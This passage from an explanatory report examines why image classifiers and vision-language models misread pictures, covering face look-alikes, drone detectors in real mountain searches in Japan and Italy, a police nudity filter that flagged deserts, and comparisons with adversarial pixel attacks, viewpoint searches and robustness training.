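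|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| SmolVLM | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL label too many objects as human, especially when the question mentions faces. If the question gave only names, they would produce 8 to 10 false positives instead of 46 to 53 and still recognise almost every real face. These estimates are probably too favourable in one respect, because the real faces in the experiment were closely cropped and easy to recognise.

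LLaVA-1.5 responded most clearly to the face-like pattern with a wording that also gave it much lower precision than names alone. A model can therefore respond to the right part of a picture and still give the wrong answer.

RetinaFace and OneFormer detect fewer faces and animals than people see in the same pictures. This is an advantage for most uses, such as sorting photos on a phone, where a picture of an outlet should not be grouped with family photos. It would be a fault in a program meant to predict what people will notice. With one description per category, the smaller version of CLIP fails to recognise 29 per cent of real faces, mostly labelling them "alien", and also detects a human face in most of the shuffled pictures.

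No comparable figures exist for shapes that resemble bodies, but wording also affected results on the forest pictures, where naming belongings alongside "person" reduced false reports. Chen and colleagues recommend testing each wording on control images, including a blank patch, before relying on a model to report whether a person is present.

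## Reports from systems in use: two mountain searches and a police image filter

Reports on software in real use are rarer than experiments and harder to check. Researchers know what the pictures in an experiment show, but a search team may have thousands of drone pictures without knowing whether the missing person is in any of them. This section covers a search in Japan, a search in Italy and a police filter in London. The evidence ranges from a paper with published code to a few sentences in a newspaper interview.

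### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on a trail in southern Nara, Japan, on 10 April 2023. Over about three weeks, the search teams' drones recorded 128 photographs and 243 videos, totaling 98.9 gigabytes. Manzini and Murphy (2023) describe how they searched this material with software in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*. They took two frames from each second of video and added the photographs, for a total of 18,759 images. Wu-Murad was still missing when they wrote the paper.

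The drones flew high over river beds, farmland and trails, with the camera pointing down. The forest was too dense for this, so the teams flew below the treetops there, with the camera at an angle. Manzini and Murphy focused on the high-altitude pictures, which take people the longest to check.

They trained the EfficientDet detector on HERIDAL, the collection of Croatian and Bosnian wilderness pictures. They rejected SARD because its flight heights, camera angles and poses differed too much from those in the search, and WiSARD because it was so new that only its creators had tested it. The detector processed each picture in tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and took 4.74 hours for the whole set.

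An early version of the detector, which Manzini and Murphy ran to get results to the searchers quickly, drew boxes in 1,522 images. After further training and with a stricter threshold (0.6 instead of 0.5), the detector drew boxes in 1,377. Manzini and Murphy looked at all of these images and passed four to the search teams. None of the four appears to show a person, but each contains something odd that Manzini and Murphy couldn't immediately explain.

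The detector routinely missed members of the search team and frequently labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. It also occasionally labelled the red and green fringes near the edges of photographs as people, presumably because of their colour. A fringe has no body-like outline, so shape probably didn't cause that error. The cause of the errors on rocks and branches is unknown, because nobody has tested the detector on control images like those in the face experiments.

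### A benchmark score of 91.5

Manzini and Murphy tested both versions on HERIDAL only after the search had ended. They scored them by the usual overlap rule and by the lenient one proposed for search and rescue:

| Version and scoring rule | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, usual rule | 58.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Early, lenient rule | 65.3% | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| Later, usual rule | 78.6% | 84.0% | 80.1% |
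| Later, lenient rule | 82.8% | 91.4% | 91.5% |

The later version scored 91.5, which was statistically equivalent to the best published result, 91.7. The developers behind that result had tuned their settings on the test pictures. The lenient rule accounts for 11.4 points of the later version's score, so comparing it with scores under the usual rule would be misleading.

The early version's lower scores also matter because its results were the first that the searchers could use. A team that had read only the headline figure would have overestimated the early version's performance by about 30 points.

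### Why the benchmark misled

Manzini and Murphy blame the training and test pictures. People in HERIDAL, SARD and WiSARD often wear bright, clean clothes, while missing people are often covered in mud. Many people in the datasets stand in the open or on a trail, and some hold the drone's controller, whereas lost people tend to seek shelter and move to lower ground. The datasets also tend to leave out backpacks and loose clothing or count them as background, so a detector may learn to ignore things that a search team would want to see.

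These differences are good reasons to expect a detector to miss a lost hiker, but they explain less well why it missed the searchers, who had not been lying in mud or sheltering for days. Another possible cause is scale, which Manzini and Murphy note varied a great deal because the drones flew over mountains at different heights. During training they had resized the HERIDAL pictures only to between 0.7 and 1.1 times their original size, so a person 60 pixels long would have measured between 42 and 66 pixels. As Venkat and Anjali's trail video showed, detection can fall sharply outside the range of sizes seen in training.

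Rotation within the picture is a less likely cause. Manzini and Murphy had flipped the training pictures and rotated them by quarter turns, so the detector had examples of people oriented in many directions. HERIDAL had also provided examples of the steep camera angle. But Manzini and Murphy didn't test any of these explanations separately, for instance by resizing the search pictures and running the detector again.

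The false positives on rocks and branches may have come from the change of landscape, since HERIDAL contains no examples of the Japanese terrain. Venkat and Anjali's detectors also produced more false positives than planned when used in new places.

The paper is strong evidence that a detector with a good benchmark score can make both kinds of error in a real search. Manzini and Murphy published the imagery, code and models, so other researchers can check the examples. The paper is weaker evidence about how common the errors were. Manzini and Murphy use "routinely" and "frequently" to describe what they noticed during the review, but they give no count of the searchers missed or the rocks reported.

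### The arithmetic of rare targets

Even a detector that performed as well in Nara as on HERIDAL would have produced mostly false positives. Precision depends on how many people there are to find:

precision = (people per picture × recall) ÷ (people per picture × recall + false positives per picture)

HERIDAL has about two people per picture. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of them and makes one false positive in every two pictures. Its precision is then 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.5), or 78 per cent. If the detector stays the same and only the number of people changes, precision falls quickly:

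| Pictures | People per picture | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL | 2 | 78% |
| One person in every 10 pictures | 0.1 | 15% |
| One person in every 1,000 pictures | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Wu-Murad in 5 of the 18,759 images | 0.00027 | 0.05% |

The last row uses an invented number of sightings because nobody knows whether Wu-Murad appears in the imagery. At half a false positive per image, the detector would produce about 9,380 false positives across the whole set, along with four or five correct alerts. Checking them all at 10 seconds each would take one person 26 hours. For one alert in ten to be correct, the detector could make only about one false positive per 460 images.

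The real detector probably produced fewer than half a false positive per image. It marked 7.3 per cent of the images, so each marked image would have needed about seven false boxes to reach that rate. The stricter threshold may be one reason. Another may be that unfamiliar pictures lowered the scores of both people and rocks, which would have reduced false positives but caused more misses.

Alerts from successive video frames are also less independent than the formula implies. One rock may trigger a dozen alerts, which a reviewer can dismiss together if the software groups them. A hiker may appear in several frames, which gives the detector more than one chance to find that person.

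### What it means to find nothing

At 10 seconds each, a person could check the 1,377 marked images in under four hours, compared with 52 hours for the full set. The false positives were therefore manageable. The missed searchers were a more serious problem because they left the team unable to judge the 17,382 images without a box.

Suppose the searchers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the missing person is somewhere in the imagery, and the software and its reviewers then find nothing. If they would have found the person 90 per cent of the time, the chance that the person is in the imagery falls to:

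(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.04

The team could then reasonably send its people elsewhere. If the search would have found the person only 20 per cent of the time, the chance is still (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or 26 per cent, and the team has learned very little. A team that relied on the benchmark's recall of 91.4 per cent would make something close to the first calculation, when the second might be more accurate.

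Someone could have estimated the detector's recall under local conditions by marking the searchers who appear in a sample of the images and counting how many the detector found. That wouldn't have given the exact recall for a muddy person under a tree, but it would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on a result with no detections.

### A red helmet on Monviso

Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old doctor, disappeared in September 2024 on Monviso, a 3,841-metre mountain in north-west Italy. The Italian mountain rescue corps searched for him again the following July. According to DroneXL (2025), which retells a Wired report, two drones photographed 183 hectares of the north face in five hours on 29 July. They took 2,600 frames from about 50 metres away.

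Software processed the frames that afternoon and marked "suspicious spots" whose colour differed from the surroundings. Fog stopped work the next day. On 31 July the team sent a drone back to one of the spots and confirmed that some red pixels were Ivaldo's helmet. A helicopter crew then recovered his body. The search had taken less than three days.

The software found the helmet, but rescuers had already narrowed down the area with data from Ivaldo's phone. They also chose which spots to fly over again. India TV (2026) reports that the software marked dozens of possible anomalies, some of which needed expert judgement. One of the anomalies led to the body. If the software marked 50, that would be about one for every 52 frames.

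No technical report appears to describe the software. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* states that the corps had developed it to recognise colours and shapes, but the drone pilot Saverio Isola credits the find to "some pixels of a different color". Isola took part in the operation, so the news reports are good evidence that a colour search led rescuers to the body. They can't show how often the method works, because a search that finds only rubbish and flowers probably doesn't attract reporters from several countries, as a recovery does.

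### Searching for odd colours

An overhead view may hide a person's face, legs and familiar outline, but a red helmet looks red from every side. It may also be visible when rocks or snow hide the rest of the body. With the camera used for the earlier examples, a helmet 25 centimetres long and 20 centimetres wide would measure about 19 by 15 pixels from 50 metres. At that size it would be hard to recognise as part of a person, but its colour would still stand out against grey rock.

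The simplest method is to search the images for a known colour. Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue* describes Loc8, a program that searches for clusters of pixels in a chosen colour, such as orange if the missing climber wore an orange jacket. A ground team had already used Loc8 on the imagery from Nara.

Anomaly detection doesn't need to know the colour. Manzini and Murphy used a method called RX, which compares each pixel with the usual colours in the picture. It measures the difference as a Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each aspect of colour normally varies. If two aspects vary independently, the squared distance is:

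D² = (difference in brightness ÷ usual variation in brightness)² + (difference in redness ÷ usual variation in redness)²

On an invented slope of grey rock, brightness has a standard deviation of 40 and redness only 5. A sunlit rock that is 80 units brighter than average but no redder has a D² of (80 ÷ 40)², or 4. A helmet of average brightness that is 60 units redder has a D² of (60 ÷ 5)², or 144. Under a bell-shaped distribution, one pixel in 10,000 would have a D² above 18.4, so a program with that cutoff marks the helmet and ignores the rock. Comparing the raw differences, 80 and 60, would have ranked the rock as more unusual than the helmet.

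The program can miss the same helmet in a more colourful scene. If autumn leaves raise the standard deviation of redness from 5 to 25, the helmet's D² drops to (60 ÷ 25)², or 5.8, and the program no longer marks it. This may be one reason colour search works better on bare mountainsides than in mixed forest. The method will also miss people whose clothes match the ground, like the person in earth tones in Venkat and Anjali's test, and mud makes this more likely.

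False positives include anything else with an unusual colour, such as a flower, a plastic bag, a painted trail marker or another hiker's tent. The program can't rank these by how much they resemble a person. Manzini and Murphy shrank every image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and used a cutoff of one in 10,000, which would mark about 105 pixels by chance even in an ordinary image.

To reduce the number of images to check, they grouped neighbouring marked pixels into clusters. They dropped clusters of fewer than 209 pixels, then kept only images with one to four clusters. That left 5,234 images, or 28 per cent of the set. They checked every one and passed none to the searchers.

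The minimum cluster size may have removed useful finds along with the noise. Shrinking a video frame from 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, for example, removes almost seven eighths of its pixels. Ivaldo's helmet would then cover about 28 pixels, far below the minimum of 209. At 2 centimetres per original pixel, a cluster of 209 pixels in the shrunken frame covers 0.66 square metres. A hiker standing below the drone would also be too small, because the box used earlier for a standing person covers only 0.15 square metres from overhead. A lying person would reach the minimum only if about three quarters of the body had an unusual colour.

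The settings, the terrain and possibly the software were different in Nara, and Wu-Murad may not have been in the pictures, so the failure there doesn't show that colour search is less effective than it seemed on Monviso. The two cases support using colour search alongside a detector for people, because colour search may find a helmet that the detector ignores, and the detector may recognise the outline of a person in brown clothes.

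Manzini and Murphy's literature review suggests that rescue teams have relied on colour more than researchers have. At least 19 published models had been trained on the three search-and-rescue datasets, but the review found records of only three approaches being used in real wilderness searches. Two of them, RX and Loc8, used colour. Searchers used RX after floods in Texas in 2015. The third was SARUAV, a commercial program whose makers say it uses a neural network but haven't published its design or training data.

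Both approaches still need people on the ground. In November 2026, Simone Lazzarini of the Italian rescue corps told Giornale di Brescia that a drone can cover in ten minutes a route that takes a ground team two hours. But in dense vegetation, drones only complement the ground teams, according to the newspaper's article *Invece di due ore, dieci minuti*.

### Deserts on seized computers

In December 2017, several websites reported that London's Metropolitan Police had software that confused deserts with naked bodies. The force used it to search seized phones and computers for pictures of drugs, guns and money. It wanted to have a better version within two to three years that could find images of child abuse. Officers would then have had to look at fewer of them.

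The reports come from one interview. Mark Stokes, the force's head of digital and electronics forensics, told The Telegraph that the software sometimes mistook a desert for an indecent image. Many people have desert screensavers, he said, and the software "picks it up thinking it is skin colour". Gizmodo quoted this from The Telegraph, and PetaPixel's *UK Police Have a Porn-Spotting AI That Gets Confused by Desert Photos* credits The Telegraph by way of Gizmodo, so it isn't a separate confirmation. Engadget's *London police will use AI to look for child porn on seized devices* (2017), also based on the interview, mentions the software's trouble with nudity but not the deserts.

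Stokes was in a good position to know that the error happened. But "sometimes" could mean one desert image in three or one in a thousand, and neither he nor the force published an error rate. The reports also don't name the software or explain how it worked.

The force handles so many pictures that even a rare error would be noticeable. Its forensics department processed 53,000 devices in the year before the interview. If one device in 100 had a desert screensaver and the software flagged half of those screensavers, officers would get 265 false positives a year from them alone.

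### Skin colour or curves

Stokes blamed colour, and the history of nudity filters makes this plausible. Early programs flagged a picture if a large enough share of its pixels were the colour of skin. Sand, copper and some kinds of wood have similar colours. Fleck and Forsyth's *Naked People Skin Filter* describes a program whose first stage looked for large regions with the colour and texture of skin. Small regions such as faces passed the colour and texture tests but covered too little of the picture to count. That size rule would not exclude a desert, because smooth, sand-coloured ground can fill most of the frame.

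*Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) reports a test on 138 pictures of naked people and 1,401 others. The system had a precision of 60 per cent and a recall of 52 per cent, or about 72 correct reports and 48 false positives. Only 3.4 per cent of the other pictures triggered a false positive. But if only one picture in 1,000 on a seized computer showed a naked person, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1.5 per cent. Targets are also rare in a mountain search, so most alerts there are wrong too.

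By 2017 it was well known that skin colour was an unreliable way to detect nudity, and many newer filters used neural networks. *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection* (2020) lists two problems with relying on skin colour: harmless pictures of faces and hands contain a lot of skin, and other objects can have the same colour. A neural network can also learn to use shape, but it may still use colour after training.

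Shape could also have caused the police software's errors, because sand dunes have smooth curves and soft shadows that can resemble a hip or a shoulder. However, the dunes come from PetaPixel's description, and Stokes is quoted as mentioning only a desert, which could be flat and stony.

Researchers could separate the two causes by testing the software on three sets of pictures: dunes turned blue, which would keep the curves but remove the skin colour; dunes in their original colour, cut into tiles and shuffled as in the face experiments; and flat sand. If the software still flagged the shuffled and flat sand but not the blue dunes, colour would be the main cause. Nobody appears to have published such a test on the police software, so the case is weak evidence that natural shapes resembling bodies cause false positives.

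### Later reports on nudity filters

Later reports describe other harmless pictures that filters flagged, none of them landscapes. When the blogging site Tumblr introduced a nudity filter in December 2018, Gizmodo reported users' complaints that it had flagged a finger, historical photographs of buses and clips from a baking programme. Gizmodo's reporters also uploaded four of Tumblr's own examples of permitted pictures, and the filter hid two of them. Skin colour could explain the finger, but it explains the buses less obviously, unless the old photographs had a brownish tint. These complaints can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people rarely report the pictures that a filter handles correctly.

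Later research has found more systematic errors. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) cites studies in which neural-network filters produced more false positives on pictures of women, and reports that different filters often disagree on borderline cases. These findings concern pictures of people, so they don't help explain the police filter's errors on pictures of deserts.

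British police forces adopted more automation after Stokes's interview. According to Police Professional's *AI to reduce the burden on child abuse Investigators* (2019), the government announced in July 2019 that all forces would get software to sort child abuse images, after trials with four forces and the National Crime Agency. In its annual report for 2021, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, found that classifiers weren't accurate enough to assess images on their own but could help staff decide which ones to check first. In that role, an analyst loses a few seconds on a desert flagged by mistake, but an abuse image with a low score may wait at the bottom of the queue.

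## How these failures compare with adversarial attacks and other changes in the input

The rocks in Nara and the desert screensavers in London fooled image classifiers by accident. Researchers have also fooled classifiers on purpose, and measured how blur, noise and similar changes affect accuracy. The resulting failures share some causes with overlooking hikers and mistaking stumps for people, but a remedy for one kind of failure often does little for another.

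### How tiny pixel changes add up

In a pixel attack, someone changes a picture's pixel values too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the classifier's label. OpenAI's *Adversarial example research* describes the best-known case, in which a small calculated change made a classifier label a panda "gibbon" with high confidence. The case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that even a very simple classifier can have this weakness if its input pictures have enough pixels.

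A classifier that only chooses between "dog" and "cat" could multiply each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by a weight and add up the products. A positive total would mean "dog" and a negative one "cat". In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one photograph is 2, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.88.

If the numbers run from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. Changing one number by one step shifts the total by only 0.00004. But if every number changes by one step, and every change lowers the total, the shifts add up to:

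150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 5.9

The total falls from 2 to −3.9, and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.02. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the total by about 0.015, so ordinary camera noise at this level wouldn't change the label. In a picture of a digit with only 784 numbers, the coordinated change would shift the total by 0.03, because there are fewer numbers to change.

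The argument is less secure for deep networks. Many of them divide the possible inputs into a huge number of regions and apply a different linear formula in each. The linear account requires a picture and its attacked version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they don't, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the account. Small shifts could still add up across regions if the formulas on either side of each boundary are similar.

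*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews another explanation, which is that networks rely on features that predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. For example, a network might rely on a faint texture common to photographs of dogs. If this is right, pixel attacks and unusual viewpoints cause errors partly for the same reason. Training rewards any pattern that goes with a label, so the network can fail when an attacker reverses that pattern or when an unusual viewpoint, such as a bus seen from above, hides it.

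Pixel attacks have remained a problem since the 2010s. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which attacked pictures made models that accept both images and text produce unsafe answers. Researchers were still proposing new defences for CLIP in 2025 and 2026. But these attacks are little threat to a search for a hiker unless someone wants to sabotage it, because, as Alcorn and colleagues note, a real scene has an infinitesimal chance of producing such a specific pattern of pixels by accident.

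### Confident labels for meaningless images

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune reported that networks confidently labelled images in which people couldn't recognise anything. A program had built these "fooling images" to get a high score for some label. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post about research on such images, explains that a model may assign a class to a much wider range of inputs than its training examples cover.

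In the introduction's example, a photograph with scores of 4, 2 and 1 had a probability of 0.84 for "dog". If an artificial image contains the same features at twice the strength, and the network only weights and adds them, the scores double to 8, 4 and 2. The probability of "dog" rises to 0.98, even though there may be no photograph of a dog with features that strong.

A stump labelled "person" is a natural counterpart to these images, though nobody searched for it. It also lies outside the training examples but on the "person" side of the boundary. Some small vision-language models also fail on meaningless images that nobody searched for. Qwen2-VL, for example, answered "human" for blank patches, though that error came from patterns in text.

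### Photographs that models got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that its creators kept because a classifier had mislabelled them. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 that labelled 85.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but only 19.0 per cent of those from ImageNet-A. The gap suggests that different networks share many errors, because the two figures would be similar if their errors were unrelated. However, the selection must also have favoured photographs that are hard for any viewer.

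ImageNet-A can't be used to estimate how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because its photographs were selected for being ones that a particular classifier got wrong. They also differ from typical photographs in many ways, so a low score doesn't measure how much of the problem is viewpoint. Ruan and colleagues note that by 2023, vision-language models such as CLIP were doing far better on this collection than older classifiers. Part of that improvement may be only because the newer models make different errors from the classifier used in the selection.

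### Blur, noise and upside-down pictures

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs altered with noise, blur, artificial weather and digital damage at several strengths. For each kind of alteration, they add up a model's error rates at all strengths and divide the sum by the same total for a reference model.

This measure partly rewards models for being accurate on clean pictures. When Saxena and colleagues used the same method on newer models, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.9 per cent, against 100 for the reference model, Gemma-3-12B (lower is better). But Qwen was wrong on 9.3 per cent of the unaltered pictures and Gemma on 14.7 per cent, so Qwen's error rate was already 63 per cent of Gemma's before the pictures were damaged. Qwen's better score is therefore little evidence of how well it copes with damage.

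The drop from each model's own clean score is more informative. Saxena and colleagues altered pictures in 49 ways and tested 11 open vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. These are the average drops for nine of the models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding:

| Change to the picture | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
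| Enlarged sixfold | 30.7 |
| Strongly warped, like a rubber sheet | 25.3 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 10.3 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Flipped left to right | 6.9 |
| Colours removed | 3.2 |

Removing the picture lowered scores by 46.7 points, so the sixfold enlargement eliminated about two thirds of the picture's benefit. Strong JPEG compression, by contrast, lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point on average. Saxena and colleagues conclude that current vision-language models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect this is because warping and resizing disrupt the patches that these models cut pictures into, but they didn't test this explanation.

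Geometric changes weren't always more harmful than colour changes, since inverting the colours did as much harm as flipping the picture top to bottom. The worst geometric changes also have little to do with viewpoint. One example is warping an object like a rubber sheet, which no camera movement does. Rotations of up to 30 degrees, slanting and altered perspective were the closest to a camera movement, and none of them was among any model's five most harmful changes on the MMBench questions.

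The flips look more relevant but are hard to interpret. A chair is about as easy to recognise in a mirror, so the 6.9-point drop from flipping pictures left to right probably comes largely from reversed writing and from questions about left and right, whose correct answers may change. Flipping top to bottom lowered scores by only 3.4 points more than that, which is weak evidence that these models have trouble recognising upside-down objects. The test also excludes the strongest models of late 2026 and doesn't show the hidden sides of objects.

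### Viewpoints chosen by a search

An attacker can choose the camera's viewpoint instead of editing pixels. ViewFool, a program from 2022, uses photographs of an object from many sides to build a neural radiance field, a network that can render the object from new positions. It then adjusts six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position, to search for views that the classifier gets wrong.

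A single bad viewpoint would be hard to reproduce with a real camera, so ViewFool looks for a whole range of them. It tries to maximise:

average penalty over the range + λ × entropy of the range

The penalty is the same one that ordinary training reduces. Entropy measures how spread out the range is, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Without the entropy term, the search tends to settle on a very narrow range.

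ViewFool tested the viewpoints it had found on eight real objects, including a pineapple and a toy-sized school bus, by filming each object from around those viewpoints. For seven of the objects, ResNet-50 mislabelled 81 to 100 per cent of the frames. It never mislabelled the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

Ruan and colleagues built a faster version called GMVFool, which can look for several separate ranges at once. It takes about three minutes per object instead of eight hours. They compared its results with those of random viewpoints:

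| Network | Random views mislabelled | Searched views mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 92% |
| DeiT-B | 32% | 81% |
| Swin-B | 20% | 74% |

Searching for bad viewpoints raised error rates most for the better networks. Swin-B, a transformer, misclassified one in five random views but three in four searched views. A high error rate on searched views shows that bad viewpoints exist and a program can find them, but a drone's camera would encounter them much less often.

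The bad views also lowered the accuracy of other models. Ruan and colleagues used one vision transformer to choose about 100,000 views of 1,000 computer-made objects, a collection they call ImageNet-V+. The best vision-language model they tested, a version of BLIP-2, fell from 83.8 per cent accuracy on ordinary renderings of the objects to 57.9 per cent on these views. The largest CLIP model fell from 76.2 to 48.5 per cent. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published results on ImageNet-V+ for the leading models of 2026.

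### Training on the worst viewpoints

Adversarial training generates inputs that a model gets wrong and adds them to its training data with the right labels. Ruan and colleagues applied this to viewpoints. For each object, GMVFool finds a range of viewpoints that the network gets wrong, and the program renders pictures from within that range. The network trains on a mixture of these pictures and ordinary ImageNet photographs. The search then continues against the updated network, which may have new weaknesses.

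Searching for hard viewpoints for every object in every round would take too long, so the program updates only some objects each time. It also sometimes renders an object from viewpoints found for another object in the same category, because two sofas, for example, tend to be hard to recognise from the same sides. This makes the training pictures more varied.

Ruan and colleagues made ten computer models for each of 100 categories, and used nine for training and one for testing. The results were:

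| Pictures added to the ImageNet training | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, searched views | ViT-B/16, searched views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Common views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Searched views | 85.7% | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Training on views found by search helped much more than training on random ones, and it didn't lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. The networks also improved on objects they hadn't trained on. Alcorn and colleagues' retraining had helped little with new objects, perhaps because they used one object per category instead of nine, though the networks, rendering and range of views also differed. Ruan and colleagues photographed their objects only from the upper half of the surrounding sphere, so their result doesn't cover views from underneath.

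The gain mostly disappeared on pictures from other sources. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 35.9 to 37.4 per cent on ObjectNet and from 64.7 to 66.0 per cent on video frames of everyday objects. On another set of real videos, it rose by 0.5 points for shoes and 5.5 points for cameras. Many of these pictures show fairly ordinary views, which leaves less room for improvement, but that can't fully explain the small gain on ObjectNet, where ResNet-50 still got most answers wrong.

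The large gains on ImageNet-V+ are less convincing because most of its objects had been in the training data. ViT-B/16's accuracy there rose from 11.8 to 75.5 per cent, but the collection shows the same 1,000 objects that Ruan and colleagues used for their training and test sets.

### The failures side by side

The table compares these failures with the two errors in ordinary pictures. "Quantities that vary" refers to the numbers that an attacker, a researcher or chance can change.

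| Failure | Who or what selects the input | Quantities that vary | Do people err too? | Do errors carry over to other models? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | An attacker | Up to 150,528 | Rarely | Often | Training on attacked pictures |
| Meaningless image | A program seeking a high score | Up to 150,528 | No, they see no object | Sometimes | A usable "none of these" label |
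| ImageNet-A photograph | Researchers, using a classifier's errors | No fixed number | Sometimes | Often, less so for newer models | More varied training data |
| Blur, noise and similar damage | The camera, the weather or a fixed program | Usually one, the strength | Yes, if the damage is severe | Often | Training on damaged pictures |
| Searched viewpoint | A program that tests a model | 6 | Usually not, if they have time | Often | Training on searched views of many objects |
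| Unusual viewpoint | Where the camera and object happen to be | 6 | In a hurry, or if the view hides the object's structure | Often in older networks, less so for merely rare views | Broader training data, or a second view |
| Shape that resembles a person | Chance | No fixed number | They see the likeness but usually know what it is | Varies widely | More labels and training on look-alikes |

A failure can happen by accident more easily when it depends on fewer quantities. In the linear example, more than 150,000 small changes had to work together, and random changes of one step per pixel barely affected the classifier. A viewpoint has only six quantities, and a drone changes several of them whenever it turns. Random poses were enough to make Inception-v3 fail.

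### Flagging unusual views

If unusual views are out-of-distribution inputs, a second program could flag them and ask a person to check. This would suit errors on objects such as stumps, which aren't on a typical list of labels, because "unknown" would be a correct answer. But a school bus on its side is still a school bus, and Alcorn and colleagues argue that a model should label such views instead of rejecting them. A self-driving car has to estimate something about an object in its path even if it can't recognise it.

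Flagging rare views would also reject many correct answers. In Michalkiewicz and colleagues' video frames, CLIP labelled 68.5 per cent of the rare views correctly, so even a perfect detector of rare views would discard about two right answers for every wrong one.

Having a person check the unstable views would leave most of the errors uncorrected, because CLIP also mislabelled 21.4 per cent of the stable views. Under the researchers' definition, about 30 in every 1,000 views are unstable. CLIP would make about 208 errors on the 970 stable views and at most 16 on the 30 unstable ones. A looser definition of "unstable" would catch more errors but also send more correct answers to the person checking.

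A real detector would also make mistakes. Programs trained on the models' features separated stable from unstable views in the video frames with an accuracy of 71 to 77 per cent. If such a program correctly classified 75 per cent of each kind, and 3 per cent of views were unstable, only about 8 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Each model would also need its own program, since the models barely agreed on which views were rare.

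If a detector draws no box around a hiker in a drone search, there is no report to flag. A program that checks the whole picture might detect that it looks unlike street-level photographs, but it would give the same warning for every picture from the flight, with or without a hiker in it.

### Training against pixel attacks

Adversarial training against pixel changes teaches a network to keep its label when a training picture changes slightly. A change of viewpoint is usually far larger than the changes this training covers. Researchers often measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each number, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose the training covers changes up to a size of 3. Spread evenly over 150,528 numbers, that is about two steps of 1/255 each. If turning a bus changes a quarter of the numbers by 0.3, the size of the change is:

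√37,632 × 0.3 = 58

That is about 19 times the limit, so the training gives no assurance that the network will still recognise the bus.

Ruan and colleagues tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-V+, including some trained against pixel attacks and others trained on pictures altered to improve resistance to blur and noise. Both groups did poorly. The best of the 40, a large transformer that had learned by reconstructing partly hidden pictures, reached only 29.4 per cent accuracy. The networks trained against pixel attacks were all versions of ResNet-50, so the test doesn't show whether a larger network would benefit more from that training.

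Viewpoint training also did little to reduce other failures, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 19.0 to 20.3 per cent. A developer who expects both adversarial attacks and steep camera angles therefore needs to train and test for each.
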